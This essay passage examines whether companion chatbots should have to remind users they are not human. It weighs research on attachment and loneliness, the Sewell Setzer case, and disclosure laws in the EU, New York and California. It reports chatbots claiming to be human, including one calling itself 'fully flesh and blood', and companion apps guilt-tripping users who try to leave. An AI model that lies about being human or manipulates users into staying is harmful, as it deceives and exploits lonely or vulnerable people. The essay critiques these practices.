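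Their most serious concern is that a vulnerable person, reminded that the companion can't be reached in this reality, might want to leave this reality to join it. Campos-Castillo says that one young person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in a final message, but nothing in that account links the wish to a reminder. She also discusses two teenagers who had been interested in "shifting" to alternate realities, and acknowledges that outside stress and mental health struggles may have driven both this interest and their chatbot use.

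Laestadius has some evidence that breaking the illusion can be dangerous. She told Kokal (2026), in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?*, that some Replika users described feeling suicidal after their companion behaved far out of character. A notice in the corner of the screen may not feel like such a change in the companion, but a reminder that Sam delivers in his own voice, in the middle of a confession, might well feel like one.

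Laestadius still wants to ban chatbots from lying about what they are. She objects to fixed reminders for people who have knowingly sought out a chatbot, and she wants research into when to send or withhold reminders.

Karen Shen and other researchers at the University of British Columbia are more hopeful. Their paper *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) analysed 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots or worried that they might be. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), they suggest that reminders within the chat could help, and Shen says some users don't know that chatbots aren't real "because they're so convincing." An expert panel of the American Psychological Association has also encouraged developers to include such reminders.

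Part of this disagreement is about which users to plan for. Someone who believes a person is typing would learn something from a reminder, and the label experiments suggest that they would then feel less close to the chatbot. The UBC study did not test whether reminders help users like Ruth. Participants who had cut down credited activities such as writing, gaming and drawing, and building relationships offline helped the most for those who were emotionally attached.

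The same study also found a notice that encourages attachment. When users try to delete a Character.AI account, a pop-up warns them that they will lose "the love we shared". One user objected to the word "we" and accused the company of knowing that its app was addictive. Recognising the tactic gives users some protection, but the message undermines the service's own reminders that its characters aren't human.

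No published trial seems to have tested reminders on people who already use companion chatbots. Laestadius told Kokal that such a trial would be difficult because the users of most concern are in emotional crisis, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory and hard to get ethical approval to study. Chatbot companies have the relevant data, and she would like them to share it and commit to publishing the findings whatever they are.

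### The death of Sewell Setzer

Without an experimental trial, people often argue from individual cases, above all that of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that the chatbot had misrepresented itself as a real person and that the product's design had contributed to her son's death. The New York Times reported in October 2024 that Setzer knew the chatbot wasn't a person, and that every chat appeared below a disclaimer that whatever the characters said was made up. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

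If the newspaper's account is right, neither knowing he was talking to an AI nor a permanent notice kept him from becoming attached. This doesn't show that notices never help, and nobody can know what he was thinking while he chatted. The notice was also weaker than the notices lawmakers are now considering. It stayed in one place, and it described the characters' words as fiction without explaining that an AI has no feelings.

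### Attachment and harm are different outcomes

Reminders are supposed to reduce harm by reducing attachment, which assumes that harm and attachment rise and fall together. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured loneliness and emotional dependence separately in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text or one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

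People assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent on the chatbot than people who chose their own. Both differences were small and faded among those who chatted longer. Because they went in opposite directions, we can't assume that a measure that lowers dependence will also lower loneliness. The result is also weak evidence against the idea that confiding reliably deepens attachment, although answering a daily prompt about gratitude is not the same as sharing a secret.

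People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and saw less of other people. Participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so lonely people may have stayed longer. This weakens the finding, which is the one most often used to show that heavy use is harmful. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole sample, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season or something else that month could explain the drop. Most had never used a companion chatbot, and average dependence was low (1.45 on a five-point scale after the first week).

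*Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026), an article for Fortune, describes a much larger French experiment that did include people who were not assigned a chatbot. Of 12,365 adults, half had personal conversations with AI chatbots for 28 days while the rest carried on as usual. The chatbot group found the conversations pleasant, but by the end they reported more loneliness and depressive feelings and lower life satisfaction than the other group. They also ate alone more often and spent less time with friends and family in person.

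The researchers compared the chatbot group with people living as normal, so this is better evidence that chatbot conversations can cause harm than anything in the ChatGPT trial. It does not necessarily contradict the loneliness experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, who mostly measured how people felt right after talking. The average harm may be slight, because Fortune reports no effect sizes and a study with over 12,000 participants could detect even a small change.

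The French participants had been asked to talk to an AI, so they presumably knew it was one. Nothing in the reported results suggests that they had to become attached to it to be worse off. Louis Fréget, one of the researchers, told Fortune that a conversation with an AI may prolong rumination and leave someone a little less inclined to go out or call a friend. If he is right, a notice may help Ruth most by getting her to put the phone down at eleven and tell her husband about the promotion. It might do that without making her any less fond of Sam, in which case a trial that measured only attachment would count the notice as a failure.

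## What disclosure laws require, and whom they protect

Whether Ruth's app has to tell her that Sam is an AI depends on where she lives. The rule with the widest reach is Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. It places a disclosure duty on the provider, the company that develops a chatbot and offers it under its own name. The provider must design the chatbot so that people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time they first interact with it. Companies based outside the EU have the same duty if they offer their chatbots there. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

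The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. Their list of covered systems includes AI companions. The Commission says the duty is meant to help people make informed decisions about a chatbot's output, avoid relying on it too much and calibrate their trust in it.

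These aims suit a chatbot that gives financial advice better than one that somebody loves. In the survey by Manoli and colleagues, Replika users stood out for their love for the chatbot and showed little extra trust in its performance. "Overreliance" could include emotional dependence, and the Commission mentions attachment when it discusses repeated notices.

### What companies must tell users

Companies can choose the form of the disclosure, as long as people will notice and understand it. For example, "You are interacting with an AI system" would be sufficient. It would not be enough to disclose this only in the terms and conditions, call the chatbot an "assistant", or state that it uses large language models. If children or people with disabilities are likely to use the chatbot, the company must make the disclosure clear to them too.

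The Commission thinks one prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough, although another passage of the guidelines asks for one at the start of each session. It treats AI companions as riskier because their users may form emotional attachments or become dependent. For these chatbots, it considers periodic reminders "likely to be necessary" but sets no interval. It also wants companies to avoid "banner blindness", in which people see a notice so often that they stop noticing it. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever a user asks what it is or seems confused about it.

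The law doesn't require the notice where it is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with an AI. Replika might not qualify for this exception, even though hardly any adult user in the studies mistook it for a person, because the Commission limits it to cases that leave almost no doubt. A company has to consider everyone who might foreseeably use its chatbot, and it can't rely on the exception if they include children or others who are less likely to realise it is an AI. Whether Ruth gets the notice therefore doesn't depend on what she herself knows. Human-looking profile pictures and personalised conversation also count against the exception. It can cover characters in a single-player video game, but not a lifelike robotic pet.

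### A subscriber of two years

Suppose Ruth lives in Dublin and has paid for Sam, her Replika companion, for two years. The Act gave existing chatbots no extra time to comply with its disclosure duty, so since August she should have seen a notice that Sam is an AI, which she already knew.

Ruth may not know how the company has instructed Sam to respond when she says good night, or whether the next update will change his personality. Article 50(1) doesn't require the company to tell her. Other EU rules offer some further protection. Data protection law entitles her to know what the company does with her data. Consumer law forbids misleading her about the main characteristics of a service. The Commission suggests that a companion app may also have to disclose its use of AI before a customer subscribes, even when the AI is obvious, but Ruth subscribed two years ago.

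The article may still change Sam's answer if she asks whether he is real, since that answer must now disclose that he is an AI.

### Companions that claim to be human

Some companion chatbots claim to be human when asked. In November 2026 a technology law scholar at the University of Leicester asked several chatbots whether they were human, and Phillips quotes their answers in *The Ticker Tape*. A Character.AI character modelled on Oscar Wilde replied that he was "quite human, I assure you". One chatbot on the companion service Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another said it was not quite human but felt very much alive. Chatbots on two similar services, Nomi and Kindroid, also claimed to be human, but mused somewhat about what the word means. Only Pi, a general conversational chatbot, answered plainly that it was an AI.

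These are single conversations, so they don't show how often companions give such answers. Anyone who opens a chat with Oscar Wilde presumably knows he is dead, which makes it easier to excuse his answer as role-play. The "flesh and blood" answer is harder to excuse that way because nothing in it signals a fiction. A company whose chatbot gave that answer to someone in the EU would have trouble reconciling it with the guidelines, even with a label above the chat.

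Answers like these are the best argument for a disclosure duty. Someone who confides in a chatbot they believe is human cannot choose whether to confide in a machine, and this wrongs them even if no harm follows. The duty also covers bots on social media, where a lonely person may have no reason to suspect that a new friend is software. The label experiments suggest that a notice would make such people feel less close to the bot.

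The duty to disclose may also help keep users aware that they are talking to an AI. Researchers found that most users know this, but companies currently market the best-known companion apps as AI. If companies could stop disclosing this while voices and avatars became more lifelike, fewer people might know. Widespread awareness today is therefore a poor reason to drop the duty.

### The case against mandated disclosure

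In their 2014 book *More Than You Wanted to Know*, the American law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider attacked disclosure requirements of every kind, including those for mortgages, medical treatment and privacy. People rarely read disclosures, often misunderstand them and seldom make better decisions because of them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that lawmakers keep requiring disclosure because it looks cheap and attracts little opposition, and that it can take the place of rules that would work.

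Much of their criticism concerns long and complicated documents, whereas an AI label takes a second to read. Ruth's problem is different, because she reads and understands the label but already knew she was talking to an AI. Oduro raises this objection to American state laws, arguing that since most users know they are not talking to a human, notices are not the most effective way to reduce isolation or harm.

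One reply is that the notice is meant to limit attachment rather than inform users. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accepts that people know they are talking to an AI but thinks they start treating it as human anyway. In Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*, he says that a reminder "interrupts that process of, in some cases, developing feelings and emotional attachment". This answers the objection, but the case for reminders then depends on a psychological prediction that experiments have so far done little to support.

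California offers some support for the worry that disclosure displaces better rules. According to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis, an early version of the state's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving out rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use them more. The final law includes neither provision. But lawmakers in California and New York have since gone beyond disclosure and regulated how companions behave with children. Adults in both states still get little protection beyond notices and a required protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

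### How often, and to whom

New York's first law on AI companions, enacted in May 2025, protects users of every age. Its section on notices, *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires a company to tell users at the beginning of an interaction that they are not communicating with a human. The company need not give this opening notice more than once a day, but it must remind users at least every three hours while an interaction continues. The notice doesn't have to mention feelings, so a user can accept it and still think that software can love.

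If Ruth lived in Albany and talked to Sam for forty minutes every night, she would see the opening notice but never the three-hour reminder. People who talk long enough to get the reminder may well be the users most at risk, but a person can become deeply attached in much shorter sessions.

The law's definition of a companion also leaves out some chatbots that people become attached to. *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (AGORA, 2025) covers systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so a New Yorker who is attached to ChatGPT might get no notice. Companies that break the law face penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

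The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed that October, requires a company to notify an adult only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. The company must always tell users it knows to be minors that they are interacting with AI. At least every three hours, it must also remind them to take a break and that the chatbot is not human. An earlier version of the bill was broader and gave everyone the three-hour reminders. A later analysis for the California Legislature reports that amendments removed them for users not known to be minors, and that the bill lost some of its support because of these and other cuts.

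Disclosure rules in the EU and California both depend on what a reasonable person would think, but the EU requires notice unless it would be obvious to that person that they are dealing with an AI, while California requires it only if that person would be misled into thinking they are dealing with a human. Ruth might therefore see a label in Dublin and none in Los Angeles. In practice the difference may be small. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that California's law doesn't explain how to apply its test, and suggests that companies facing possible lawsuits may want to disclose anyway.

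By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that all twelve require disclosure. Washington's law goes furthest because it also requires companies to keep their chatbots from expressly claiming to be human to any user, child or adult. That would directly address answers like the ones Phillips collected.

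### Rules on how companions behave

Washington's ban is close to a design rule, which changes what the chatbot does whether or not the user's beliefs change. The EU has had two such rules since February 2025, in Article 5 of the AI Act. One bans AI that distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The other bans AI that does so by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both apply only where the distortion causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Commission notes that a system can comply with the disclosure requirements in Article 50 and still be illegal under Article 5.

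A companion's guilt-inducing plea to a user who is trying to leave is arguably manipulative, and it could work on someone who knows that software wrote it. But a few more minutes of conversation are not significant harm, so a regulator would have to show something worse, such as a user who withdrew from family because leaving the chatbot felt cruel. Loneliness isn't on Article 5's list of vulnerabilities, and it is unclear whether it counts as a "specific social situation". Article 5 could apply to the worst companions, but it probably doesn't cover ordinary attachment.

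The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would address addictive design and manipulative interfaces. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The proposal would then need approval from the European Parliament and national governments, so the act places no duties on companion apps yet.

New York has gone much further, though only for minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18 from 1 January 2027. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human or feels human emotions, imply that it has a personal relationship with the user, flatter the user or ask unprompted questions about the user's feelings. It also may not use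 personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Each violation can cost a company up to $25,000.

These bans cover most of the steps by which Ruth became attached. Sam's reply about her lost promotion drew on something she had said a week earlier, so the law would bar such a reply to a seventeen-year-old in New York. If the intimacy process model is correct and perceived responsiveness drives attachment, this law should do more than any label to prevent it, although nobody has tested that.

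The same rule can block harmless replies. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit. If a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a candy bar with peanuts in it, the law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn the child. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Forum, told Levy that the law leaves open "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

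California's new law for children, SB 1119, relies more on process. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) deletes the three-hour reminder for known minors that SB 243 had introduced a year earlier. From July 2027, companies must instead give children a notice and repeat it "periodically". They must also take reasonable measures to keep chatbots from claiming to be sentient, expressing romantic interest in a child or encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support. By default, the chatbot won't carry memories from one conversation to the next, and children can use it for up to an hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also assess the risks and submit to independent audits. Brinsa observes that, unlike New York's law, these requirements give a company a process to point to when something goes wrong.

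### What adults stand to lose

Both states' rules for children affect adults through age checks. In New York, a company may offer the twelve features only to users it has determined are not minors, and it can't take a user's word for it. The law requires companies to offer at least one method of checking that avoids government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the information immediately. Even so, someone who tells Sam things she hasn't told her husband may not want to prove anything about herself to the company that runs Sam. California lets companies either determine users' ages or apply most of the children's protections to everyone.

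An adult in New York who refuses the check could find on 1 January that her companion no longer acts as if they had a relationship and can't bring up what she told it the day before. Taking the check would restore the companion, whereas Replika's users had no way to opt out of the changes they grieved over in 2023. The law's definition is also broad enough to cover general assistants, which some people love without having used a companion app. The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version covered homework tools and coding assistants. The final law exempts tools for research or technical help only if they can't respond on other topics.

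Oduro proposes limits that would protect adults directly. States would ban chatbots from simulating human presence or suggesting physical closeness, restrict designs that discourage people from leaving, and require conversations to become less intense over time. Oduro would also keep notices but require them to explain the chatbot's limitations, the risks to mental health and the signs of dependence. Ruth may not know these things, and in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, a warning with new information had more effect than a label. But Oduro wants the notices to appear during emotionally heavy exchanges, when Laestadius fears an interruption could hurt.

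Some of these limits would take away what users want from a companion chatbot. The man who dressed his Replika in a hoodie for a camping trip wanted her to seem present, and he knew that he was role-playing. A ban on simulated presence would spoil the trip without correcting a false belief. The ban might be justified if such role-play harmed people like him, but most of the evidence of harm comes from studies of general chatbot use, which can't isolate the effect of one feature.

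The case for banning chatbots from manipulating users who say goodbye is much stronger. Few people would ask for a companion that makes them feel guilty about going to bed, and Ruth would lose very little under such a ban. Sam could still remember her spring, ask how the week had gone, and say good night when she did.
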